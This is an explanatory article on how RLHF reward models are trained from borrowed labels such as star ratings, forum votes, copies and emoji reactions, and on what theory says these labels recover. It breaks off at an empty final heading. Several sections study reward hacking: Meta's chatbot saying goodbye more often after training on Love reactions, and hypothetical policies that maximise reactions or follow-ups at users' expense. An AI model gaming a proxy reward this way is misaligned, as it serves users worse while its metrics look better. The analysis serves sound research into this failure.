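# What reward models learn from ratings, reviews, clicks, votes and moderation flags collected for other purposes

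## Preference labels and the labels used in their place

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another AI system, called the policy. It takes in a request and a reply and returns one number, which is higher for a better reply. Developers train the policy to obtain higher scores. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. So developers collect these preferences, fit a reward model to them, and use the model instead of people to produce the very large number of scores that training requires. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard stage in making chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

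The judgements cost money, though, and websites already hold enormous numbers of recorded reactions, such as star ratings, reviews, forum votes, clicks, emoji and moderation flags. Developers often train on these instead. A borrowed label is one that somebody collected for another purpose and a developer reuses as a sign of preference. The target preference is the judgement that the developer wants the reward model to represent, which may never have been recorded. How closely a borrowed label matches the target preference depends a good deal on who gave the label, what they were looking at and what they thought they were doing.

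### From a pair of answers to a trained policy

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model, adding a small final layer that outputs a number rather than the next word. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, then

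$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice:

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

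Suppose the model scores reply A at 1.5 and reply B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the scores only a little. If the labeler chose B, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores nearly three times as hard, in B's favour.

Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself. Disagreement among labelers also makes the gap between the scores smaller. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 1 if 73 labelers in 100 choose A, and at 0.2 if 55 do. The gap reflects how often people chose A, which need not match how much better A is.

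Developers then use the scores to train the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. Labelers wrote example replies, and OpenAI trained a copy of GPT-3, the initial policy, to imitate them. Labelers next ranked several model replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, the policy replied to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the replies, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely.

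Left unchecked, this last step tends to go wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and far outside that range training can turn up replies that score well and are bad. Raising the score through features that do not serve the target preference is known as reward hacking. The usual protection is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write as

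$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability of that reply under the policy and $\rho$ its probability under the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reply that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.3 points. The policy can still change, but each step away has to earn its cost.

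Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without changing the policy. The policy generates n replies to a prompt, say 16, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of ranking among the standard uses of reward models. Errors matter here too, since the highest of 16 scores is more likely than an ordinary one to be too high.

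Some developers have moved away from Bradley–Terry scoring. The reward model for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano was a large language model that reasoned in words about two replies before giving each a score from 1 to 5. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several recent studies in which such generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry ones and reduced the risk of reward hacking. Generative reward models still learn from recorded preferences, so it still matters where the labels came from.

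### What a purpose-collected comparison involves

A purpose-collected comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better, made under instructions in order to train a reward model. InstructGPT is the best-documented early case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened partly on their agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement. The contractors followed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They ranked four to nine replies to a user's prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

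The labels' meaning depended on the instructions. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it said these were what it really cared about. So even labels collected specifically for training did not quite record the target preference. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that the labelers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user intended. Training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

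Other developers have varied the protocol. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two replies from different model variants, and rated the winner "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta used this rating in the loss to require a larger score gap when the annotator saw a larger difference in quality. This partly fixes the confusion between how often people prefer a reply and how strongly they prefer it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), another NVIDIA project, annotators picked one of seven options and wrote a justification. The developers then averaged the three most similar judgements on each pair and excluded tied pairs from training.

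### Labels that people gave for other reasons

The table sets this kind of judgement beside the labels that developers borrow.

| Label | Who gives it | Question the person answers | What the person saw | Why someone collected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-collected comparison | A paid labeler with instructions | Which output is better by these criteria? | The prompt and two or more outputs side by side | To train a reward model |
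| Star rating or review | A customer who chose to comment | How satisfied am I with this product, film or meal? | The thing itself, often with other people's ratings | To guide other buyers |
| Forum vote | Any reader with an account | Should this post stand higher or lower? | The post in its thread, often with its author and current score | To sort posts |
| Click, copy or skip | Any user, usually without meaning to give an opinion | Do I want to open this, keep it or move on? | For a click, a title or preview; for a copy, the text | To log use and improve the product |
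| Emoji or thumbs reaction | A user or acquaintance who felt like responding | How do I feel about this, or what do I want to signal? | One message in its conversation | To let people respond, or to monitor quality |
| Sentiment label | An annotator, or a rule that converts stars | Is this text positive or negative in tone? | One text by itself | To measure opinion |
| Moderation flag | A reader who objects, or a moderator | Does this break the rules? | One item, sometimes with its thread | To remove or hide content |

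Several of these labels describe something other than the text the reward model reads. The stars on a blender review, for example, rate the blender. A model trained to predict stars from review text learns which texts express satisfaction, so it will score a badly written rave above a careful complaint. Moderation flags do concern the text, but people don't flag replies for being dull, so an unflagged post may still be useless.

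Of these substitute labels, forum votes are the closest to a comparison of answers, because a reader may well have seen several answers to the same question before voting. But the reader had no instructions and may have voted for a joke, or for the only answer visible without scrolling.

### Turning a borrowed label into a reward

The most direct way to turn a label into a reward is to train a model to predict the label, such as the number of stars or the probability of a click, and use the prediction as the reward. Meta did this with the Love reactions that people gave to its chatbot's replies. For a yes-or-no label, the usual loss is $-\ln p$ when the label is present and, more problematically, $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is absent, where $p$ is the predicted probability.

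*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models whether a user copies a chatbot's reply as $Y = Y^* \times T$, where $Y$ is 1 if a copy is recorded, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the reply, and $T$ is 1 if the user would copy a reply they liked. A copy means that the user liked the reply, but a missing copy may mean that the user disliked it, or liked it and simply read it. People copy factual answers into documents but rarely copy friendly remarks, so response propensity, the probability that a person leaves any label given what they saw, differs between kinds of reply. This produces selection bias, meaning that the labelled cases differ systematically from the unlabelled ones.

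Suppose users like 80 of every 100 factual answers and 80 of every 100 conversational replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and one in twenty of the conversational replies they like. A model that predicts copying perfectly will score factual answers at 0.40 and conversational replies at 0.04, even though users like both equally often. The formula also makes copies look like better evidence of preference than they are, because it assumes that nobody copies a reply they dislike, and people do paste broken code into a search engine to find out what is wrong with it.

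Pairing avoids part of this. The developer takes two items that answer the same question, labels the one with the better borrowed score "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss as if a labeler had compared them. The best-known dataset built this way is Stanford Human Preferences, which has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to law. Researchers still train on it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, uses four of its forums, including baking and philosophy.

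Suppose someone asks a baking forum why a loaf collapsed. An answer posted at noon gets 12 votes. Of the other three answers, one posted at 10 a.m. gets 40, one at 11 a.m. gets 4, and one the next morning gets 20. If a developer compares raw votes, the noon answer beats the 11 a.m. answer and loses to the other two, although the 10 a.m. answer had more time to collect votes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains how Stanford Human Preferences uses timestamps to deal with this problem: a comment counts as preferred only if it has more votes and has not been visible for longer. This rule gives no preference between the noon and 10 a.m. answers. Developers working with Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, have instead taken the base-2 logarithm of one plus the votes, rounded it, and paired only answers whose results differ. (They also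 add a point for an answer that the asker accepted, which does not apply here.) The noon answer and the next morning's answer both score 4 by this method, so they are not paired.

| Other answer | Votes | Raw votes | Timestamp rule | Rounded logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 40 | Noon answer loses | No pair | Noon answer loses |
| 11 a.m. | 4 | Noon answer wins | Noon answer wins | Noon answer wins |
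| Next morning | 20 | Noon answer loses | Noon answer loses | No pair |

The votes are the same in each column, but the developer's rule determines which comparisons are made from them. Each pair records only which answer got more votes, so 12 votes against 4 trains the model exactly as 12 against 11 would. Pairing answers to the same question cancels the effect of the question's popularity, which is an improvement over predicting vote counts, but it can't cancel the effects of differences between the answers, such as a famous author or a place at the top of the page. These differences are hidden context, meaning information that influenced the label but isn't in the reward model's input.

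The remaining option is to use an existing classifier's output as the reward instead of training a new reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did this in one experiment with a classifier of Amazon reviews, using the log odds that a review was positive, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, as the reward. A text that the classifier rates 90% likely to be positive gets a reward of 2.2, one at 99% gets 4.6 and one at 99.9% gets 6.9. Most readers would call all three positive, but the policy still gets more reward for making its text more gushing. The reward also reflects whatever the classifier learned from its own labels, which the developer often hasn't seen.

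### Thumbs and arena votes

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside many chatbots' replies produce labels that fall between the two kinds. These labels concern a model's output and come from the person who wanted the answer. But the user sees only one reply and is given no criteria for judging it, and most users can ignore the buttons. Companies also collect these ratings to monitor a product, whatever they later do with them. In most respects the ratings are like other reactions, and it is just as unclear what a missing one means.

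Votes on model-comparison sites only just count as borrowed labels, because they are closer to purpose-collected comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two models and votes for one. The site had received around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and its operators gathered them to rank models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists a commercially usable subset of a public set of Arena votes among the data for its reward model, alongside purpose-collected comparisons and synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. The votes have the right format for training a reward model, and the voters know what they meant by their prompts, which InstructGPT's labelers did not. But the voters are not screened or given shared criteria, so a voter may be rewarding accuracy, length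 or a pleasant tone, and the developer has no instructions to consult to find out which.

### Why developers borrow, and what they give up

An obvious reason to borrow labels is to save money. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at around half a million dollars, describes vendors who favour large or famous customers, and expects a larger share of the early batches to be discarded. Clicks and copies, by contrast, accumulate as people use a product. Many newcomers now save money by using judgements from AI models instead, but those judgements leave open the question of what real users want, whereas copying an answer into a document at least shows that the person had a use for it.

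Scale is another reason to use substitute labels. Of the 2.9 million comparisons that *Llama 2* lists for reward modelling, 1,038,480 came from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from Stanford Human Preferences, together about 38%. Meta used public data to start training its reward models while its own annotators were still at work. It kept the data afterwards because it saw no harm from them and thought they might help the reward model generalise and prevent reward hacking. The 38% overstates the two datasets' influence, because the final mixture for the helpfulness reward model included all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons but only a sample of the rest.

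Forum answers have the further drawback that people wrote them, while a reward model has to judge the policy's outputs. Clicks on a chatbot's own replies do not have this problem. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if the policy's outputs change and the training data do not, so Meta collected new comparisons on its latest models every week. A developer who collects comparisons this way can also rewrite the instructions for the next batch if the last one rewarded the wrong thing, which is impossible with old forum votes.

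Comparisons collected specifically to train reward models also contain errors and biases. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, so random guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one summarisation task. Their summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers used copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. Lambert adds that paid comparisons can favour long answers, familiar formatting and flattery, and that the people who write labeling guidelines often fail to anticipate these biases.

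A more basic objection is that each of the method's assumptions is open to dispute. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists them: that people have preferences, that someone can measure all of them, that a higher score means better behaviour, and that a single model can represent many people by pooling their choices. Preferences shift as a labeler works through a long queue, screen layout affects choices, and economists disagree about whether different people's preferences can be added together at all. The practical reply is that the method works well enough. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data did so at about the same rate. That is good evidence that the reward model captured something shared,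 though both groups came from the same vendors and neither consisted of the users who had written the prompts.

Borrowed labels require all of these assumptions, plus the assumption that a reaction given for another reason reveals the preference the developer wants to learn. That assumption can fail, since a long visit to a page can mean that the reader was absorbed or that the answer was hard to find. Lambert and colleagues give page-viewing time, closing a tab and repeating a question to a chatbot as examples of such signals. They warn against using these signals without asking how they will interact with their original setting once a model trained on them is deployed there.

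## What theory says a reward model recovers from such labels

Theorists who study borrowed labels usually assume that the developer has unlimited data and a reward model that fits it perfectly. Real developers have neither, but any error that remains under these assumptions must come from the labels themselves, so collecting more of the same labels won't remove it.

### Liking a reply and reacting to it

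This kind of error can occur even under the formula $Y = Y^* \times T$, which Wang and colleagues use to model copying. A reply's learned reward is the share of readers it satisfies times $t$, the share of satisfied readers who react. A worse reply can therefore get a higher reward than a better one if $t$ differs enough between them.

Suppose a factual answer satisfies 80% of its readers, and 0.1% of the satisfied readers react. A warm farewell satisfies 50%, and 0.4% of those react. The answer gets a reward of 0.08% and the farewell 0.2%, so training pushes the policy towards farewells. The answer satisfies 1.6 times as many readers, so the farewell gets the higher reward whenever its satisfied readers are more than 1.6 times as likely to react. Meta's chatbot did say goodbye more often after training on Love reactions.

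After a million views of each reply, the developer can expect about 800 reactions to the answer and 2,000 to the farewell. That gap is too wide to be chance, and more data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Including the readers who didn't react doesn't correct the ranking. The answer satisfied 79.98% of its readers who didn't react, almost the same share as among all its readers, but the usual loss counts each missing reaction as evidence against the answer.

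The developer also cannot recover the two factors from the reactions alone. A reaction rate of 0.2% could mean that a text satisfied half its readers and 0.4% of those reacted, or that it satisfied a fifth and 1% of those reacted. Separating the factors requires other evidence, such as a survey, or an assumption about which texts make people react. Wang and colleagues' correction method estimates both factors, but their proof that it removes the bias requires the estimates to be right. They also chose the response propensities used in their tests. The reversal follows from simple arithmetic, but its likelihood in a real product depends on how much $t$ varies between replies to the same prompt, which neither the formula nor those tests can show.

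### When borrowing does no harm

A learned reward can differ from the target preference and still be perfectly usable. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it only has to put outputs in the right order. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, they require for any two outputs that

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

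They apply this to any pair of replies, including replies to different prompts. For choosing among replies to one prompt, it is enough that the borrowed label ranks them in the same order as the target. If satisfied readers were equally likely to react to every reply to a given prompt, the reward would be satisfaction multiplied by a constant, which would preserve the ranking. It wouldn't matter that people react more to recipes than to tax advice, because the two are never replies to the same prompt.

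Random mistakes don't matter much either, given enough data. Sun and colleagues assume that a judge picks the better output more than half the time, and does so more reliably when the gap between the outputs is wide. In one simple case they work out, a model can learn the right order from judges who label only 67.5% of pairs correctly. The farewell example breaks this assumption. If one reader sees the answer and another sees the farewell, and we keep only the cases in which exactly one of them reacts, the farewell gets the reaction about 71% of the time, so the label favours the better reply only about 29% of the time.

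Even if a reward model ranks replies in the correct order, so that its best policy is also the best for users, training can make the policy worse before it gets there. Suppose a bad, a middling and an excellent reply are worth 0, 6 and 10 to users, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 10. Best-of-n sampling picks the same reply with either set of numbers. But a policy that always gives the middling reply is worth 6 and scores 2, while a policy that gives the bad and excellent replies equally often is worth 5 and scores 5. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score and leaves users worse off.

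Skalse et al. (2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*) call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. They prove that, across all policies, including randomised ones, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or one is a rescaled copy of the other. Almost every useful reward therefore fails the test. This means that some change in policy would raise the substitute reward and lower the true one, but not that a particular developer's training will produce such a change.

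### Pooling people who disagree

Readers differ in what they want as well as in whether they react, and the reward model usually can't see who gave which label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, model this hidden context by letting an output's value depend on both its text and a hidden variable, such as the judge's identity or criterion. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on the pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. This ranking can differ from the one a majority vote would give.

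Suppose 60% of readers rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins and the scores that Bradley–Terry training would converge to if every pair came up equally often. A's score is set to 0 because only differences between scores matter.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
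| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The fitted model ranks B first and gives A only a 42% chance of beating it, although 60% of readers prefer A to B. Reply C causes this, even though no reader ranks it first, because every reader prefers B to C but not all of them prefer A to C. If C were not in the data, the model would rank A first.

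B is a defensible choice because no reader ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. But the developer never decided to use this rule, and voters can exploit it. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Hired labelers have little reason to do this, but people who vote on a forum often care which post ranks highest.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If, for example, including the information were a 1-point inconvenience for the 80% of students with high incomes and a 20-point benefit for the rest, it would produce an average gain of 3.2 points per student,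 but 80% of comparisons would favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving great weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

If the effects of hidden context are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions the reward model still ranks outputs by their average value. A judge's passing mood might meet this assumption, but a famous author's name doesn't, because it helps the same answer every time. The assumption is therefore doubtful for borrowed labels when the hidden context is attached to the output, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the resulting error.

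Some evidence suggests that a hidden criterion matters in real data, though it comes from comparisons collected for training reward models. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful reply in one half and the more harmless reply in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then had them score replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. They also estimated how much of the variation in an output's value the visible text explained. One version of their method gave 89% for the helpful half, 77% for the harmless half and 53% for the two together.

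In general, a developer can't work out from the comparisons that there are two groups of people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result by Qin and co-authors that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Suppose half the readers rank three outputs A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The pairwise data are identical, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second.

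### What the scores mean when Bradley–Terry is false

The Borda result assumes that every pair comes up equally often, which may not hold for forum data. Munos, Valko and colleagues show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the learned reward depends on which outputs people compared. A reply's score is in effect a comparison with the other replies in the training data, so the same reply can get a different score if those other replies change.

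Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), with each pair weighted by how often it appears. No set of three scores can reproduce the 60%, 60% and 100% in the example above, so the fit is approximate, and it is closest on the most common pairs. If A against B makes up more than half of the comparisons and the other two pairs share the rest equally, A's score overtakes B's, even though nobody's preferences have changed. On a forum, the mix of pairs depends on who happened to post and on the developer's pairing rule.

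Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items. They trained models on preferences that obeyed the Bradley–Terry formula and on preferences altered to break it without changing the closest Bradley–Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones, because scores alone couldn't express the altered preferences.

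Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's own preferences are consistent. A majority may prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people of nearly equal size, where slightly changing the group sizes switches the best policy under a Bradley–Terry reward from always giving one reply to always giving another. They propose using a model that predicts which of two replies people prefer, and a policy that no other policy beats on average. In their example, that policy mixes the three replies almost evenly. It is hard to tell whether real vote data contain many such cycles when most pairs of replies are compared only once, if at all.

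When does the formula hold exactly? One sufficient condition, according to Pukdee and colleagues, is that for each prompt the chosen and rejected replies come independently from two separate distributions. The score is then

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ is the probability of reply $y$ among the chosen replies to prompt $x$ and $p_-$ its probability among the rejected ones. A reply that turns up four times as often among the winners as among the losers scores 1.39, whatever made it win. The condition fails if, for instance, somebody produced the better reply by editing the worse one.

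A reward model can fit its labels well even when they measure the wrong thing. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each judge sees a reply's true reward plus a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases for the two replies being compared follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution centred on zero. If every voter gives a famous author's answer one extra point, the formula still fits perfectly, but the answer's reward includes that point. The model will predict new votes from the same forum very well, so testing it on those votes can't reveal the problem.

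### What else the person could have chosen

A choice is evidence of preference only relative to the alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built this idea into a general formula for learning rewards from behaviour. They had robots in mind, but the formula applies just as well to clicks:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

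Here $C$ is the set of options the person had, $\psi$ maps each option to an outcome that the reward can score, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. With two replies and $\beta$ at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone instead. $\psi$ maps switching it off to the robot standing still from then on, so the choice implies that standing still was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

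To apply the formula, a developer must specify $C$ and $\psi$, and neither is obvious for borrowed labels. A thumbs-down, for example, could be a low score for the reply or a judgement that it fell short of what the user expected. Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one, citing experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. If so, a user of an excellent chatbot may give a thumbs-down to a reply that would have delighted the user of a poor one. Pooling ratings across products, or across years in which chatbots improved, would then mix different standards.

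Mistakes about which options people considered cause even more trouble, because people can't choose what they didn't notice, and they notice what is near the top of a page. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who sees only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

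Freedman and colleagues then simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds. A simulated person showed a robot the best path available to them, and the robot inferred what the person valued from that path and the options it assumed they had. The study measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true options. When the best path was open to the person and the robot knew of it, wrong assumptions about the other paths made almost no difference on average. When the robot wrongly assumed that the best path was open to the person, mean regret was 0.228 if the robot knew of every path the person did have, and 2.059 if it didn't.

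The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so a few very bad cases produced most of that last figure. In the worst cases, the person had only poor paths to choose from and picked the least bad one, which was also the worst of the paths the robot assumed were available. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted the opposite of what they wanted.

Something similar could happen on a forum. Readers might see two weak answers at the top of a thread, vote for the better of the two and never scroll down to a good answer. The dataset then pairs the weak answer they voted for with the good one and marks the weak one as chosen. The timestamp rule in Stanford Human Preferences removes such a pair if the weak answer has been visible for longer, but a newer answer can also be at the top. We can't tell how often this happens from vote totals, because they don't record which answers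 each voter had read. The regret figures come from artificial worlds with mostly random sets of options, so they show which mistakes are dangerous but not how much harm they do in real data.

### Engagement that the user regrets

The copying formula assumes that only satisfied people react, but dissatisfied people are more likely to produce some signals. Suppose 20% of satisfied users send a chatbot another message, and 60% of dissatisfied users do, because they still need an answer. A reply that satisfies 90% of users gets a follow-up 24% of the time, and one that satisfies 50% gets a follow-up 40% of the time. A policy trained to maximise follow-ups will therefore learn to give worse replies.

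People may also keep consuming something without wanting to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online content to a bowl of crisps at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host refills it, although the guest may have hoped somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it. The paper models the user as having an impulsive self (system 1) and a deliberate self (system 2), and treats the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones.

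Each item, such as a post or video, is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. Independently of that, each item triggers system 1's urge to continue with probability $p$, and the user can't leave while the urge lasts. If the user visits at all, the expected length of a session, in items, is

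$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and its expected net value to system 2 is

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the items that the user consumed only because of system 1. (This $T$ is a length of time, unrelated to the $T$ in the copying formula.) If the second formula is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away. The table gives some cases with $\bar v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$.

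| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| As hard to stop as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The first two changes both lengthen the session from 5 items to 7. One makes the user better off and the other removes most of the value the user gets, but a company that records only session length can't tell them apart. If the company keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only $p$, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net value.

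This happens even though the company in the model only wants to make users happy. In another version of the model, content that is harder to stop is also more enjoyable, and engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge. So the theory doesn't imply that engagement is always a bad label. Which case applies depends on $p$, $q$ and $\bar v$, which nobody can infer from session lengths. Judging engagement a bad label also assumes that system 2's preferences are the ones that count, and some people would say that an evening of silly videos was exactly what they wanted.

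### Why a good correlation can fail in training

Even if reactions correlated strongly with quality in past data, they may not after training. The correlation was measured on an earlier model's replies, and the purpose of training is to change the replies.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this point. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a starting policy. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the starting policy did. In one example, self-driving cars in a traffic simulation were trained to raise the average speed, which goes with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. The trained cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars waiting to join it stood still.

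The same thing can happen to the chatbot with the farewells. Suppose its logs look like this:

| Reply | Share of past replies | Readers satisfied | Readers who react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 29% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Good answer | 70% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Farewell | 1% | 50% | 0.20% |

Across these replies, the correlation between satisfaction and reaction rate is 0.87, which most developers would find reassuring. It is high because farewells are rare and, among ordinary answers, better ones get more reactions. But a policy trained only to maximise reactions will say farewell every time, which triples the reaction rate and lowers the share of satisfied readers from 62.3% to 50%.

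Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly this can go:

$$G \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

$G$ is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, $\tilde G$ is the gain in the proxy, and $\kappa$ is the correlation. Each gain is measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved. For a chatbot that gives single replies, it is the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's replies, minus one.

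A policy that always gives the good answer makes that answer 1.43 times as likely, so $\chi^2$ is 0.43 and the formula guarantees that satisfaction rises by at least 6.6 percentage points. It actually rises by 17.7. A policy that always says farewell makes the farewell 100 times as likely, so $\chi^2$ is 99 and the formula allows satisfaction to fall by up to 12.5 points. It falls by 12.3. The correlation is the same in both cases, but they differ in how rare the favoured reply was when the developer measured it.

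This is a reason to use the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model, but the penalty has to be strong enough. If the reward is the log odds of a reaction and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty still produces a farewell 99% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, that falls to 3%, and satisfaction rises to 74% because the policy mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. The reaction data would mislead a developer choosing between the two settings, since the weaker penalty produces more than twice as many reactions.

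Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea on language models, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The usual penalty raised it to 16.81, and one based on $\chi^2$ raised it to 16.94. These gains are small, and they are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only by checking against the "true" reward. That reward was itself a model's score, so the test measures one model's errors against another model's scores and doesn't show what people would have thought of the replies.

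A developer with only borrowed labels can't calculate the guarantee, because it requires the correlation with the target preference on the starting model's own outputs. A correlation measured on forum posts might not carry over to those outputs. To estimate the correlation properly, the developer would need people to judge a sample of the starting model's replies by the target standard. That is far less work than labelling enough replies to train on, but a modest sample could easily contain no farewells.

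## Experiments on how people rate, vote, click and flag

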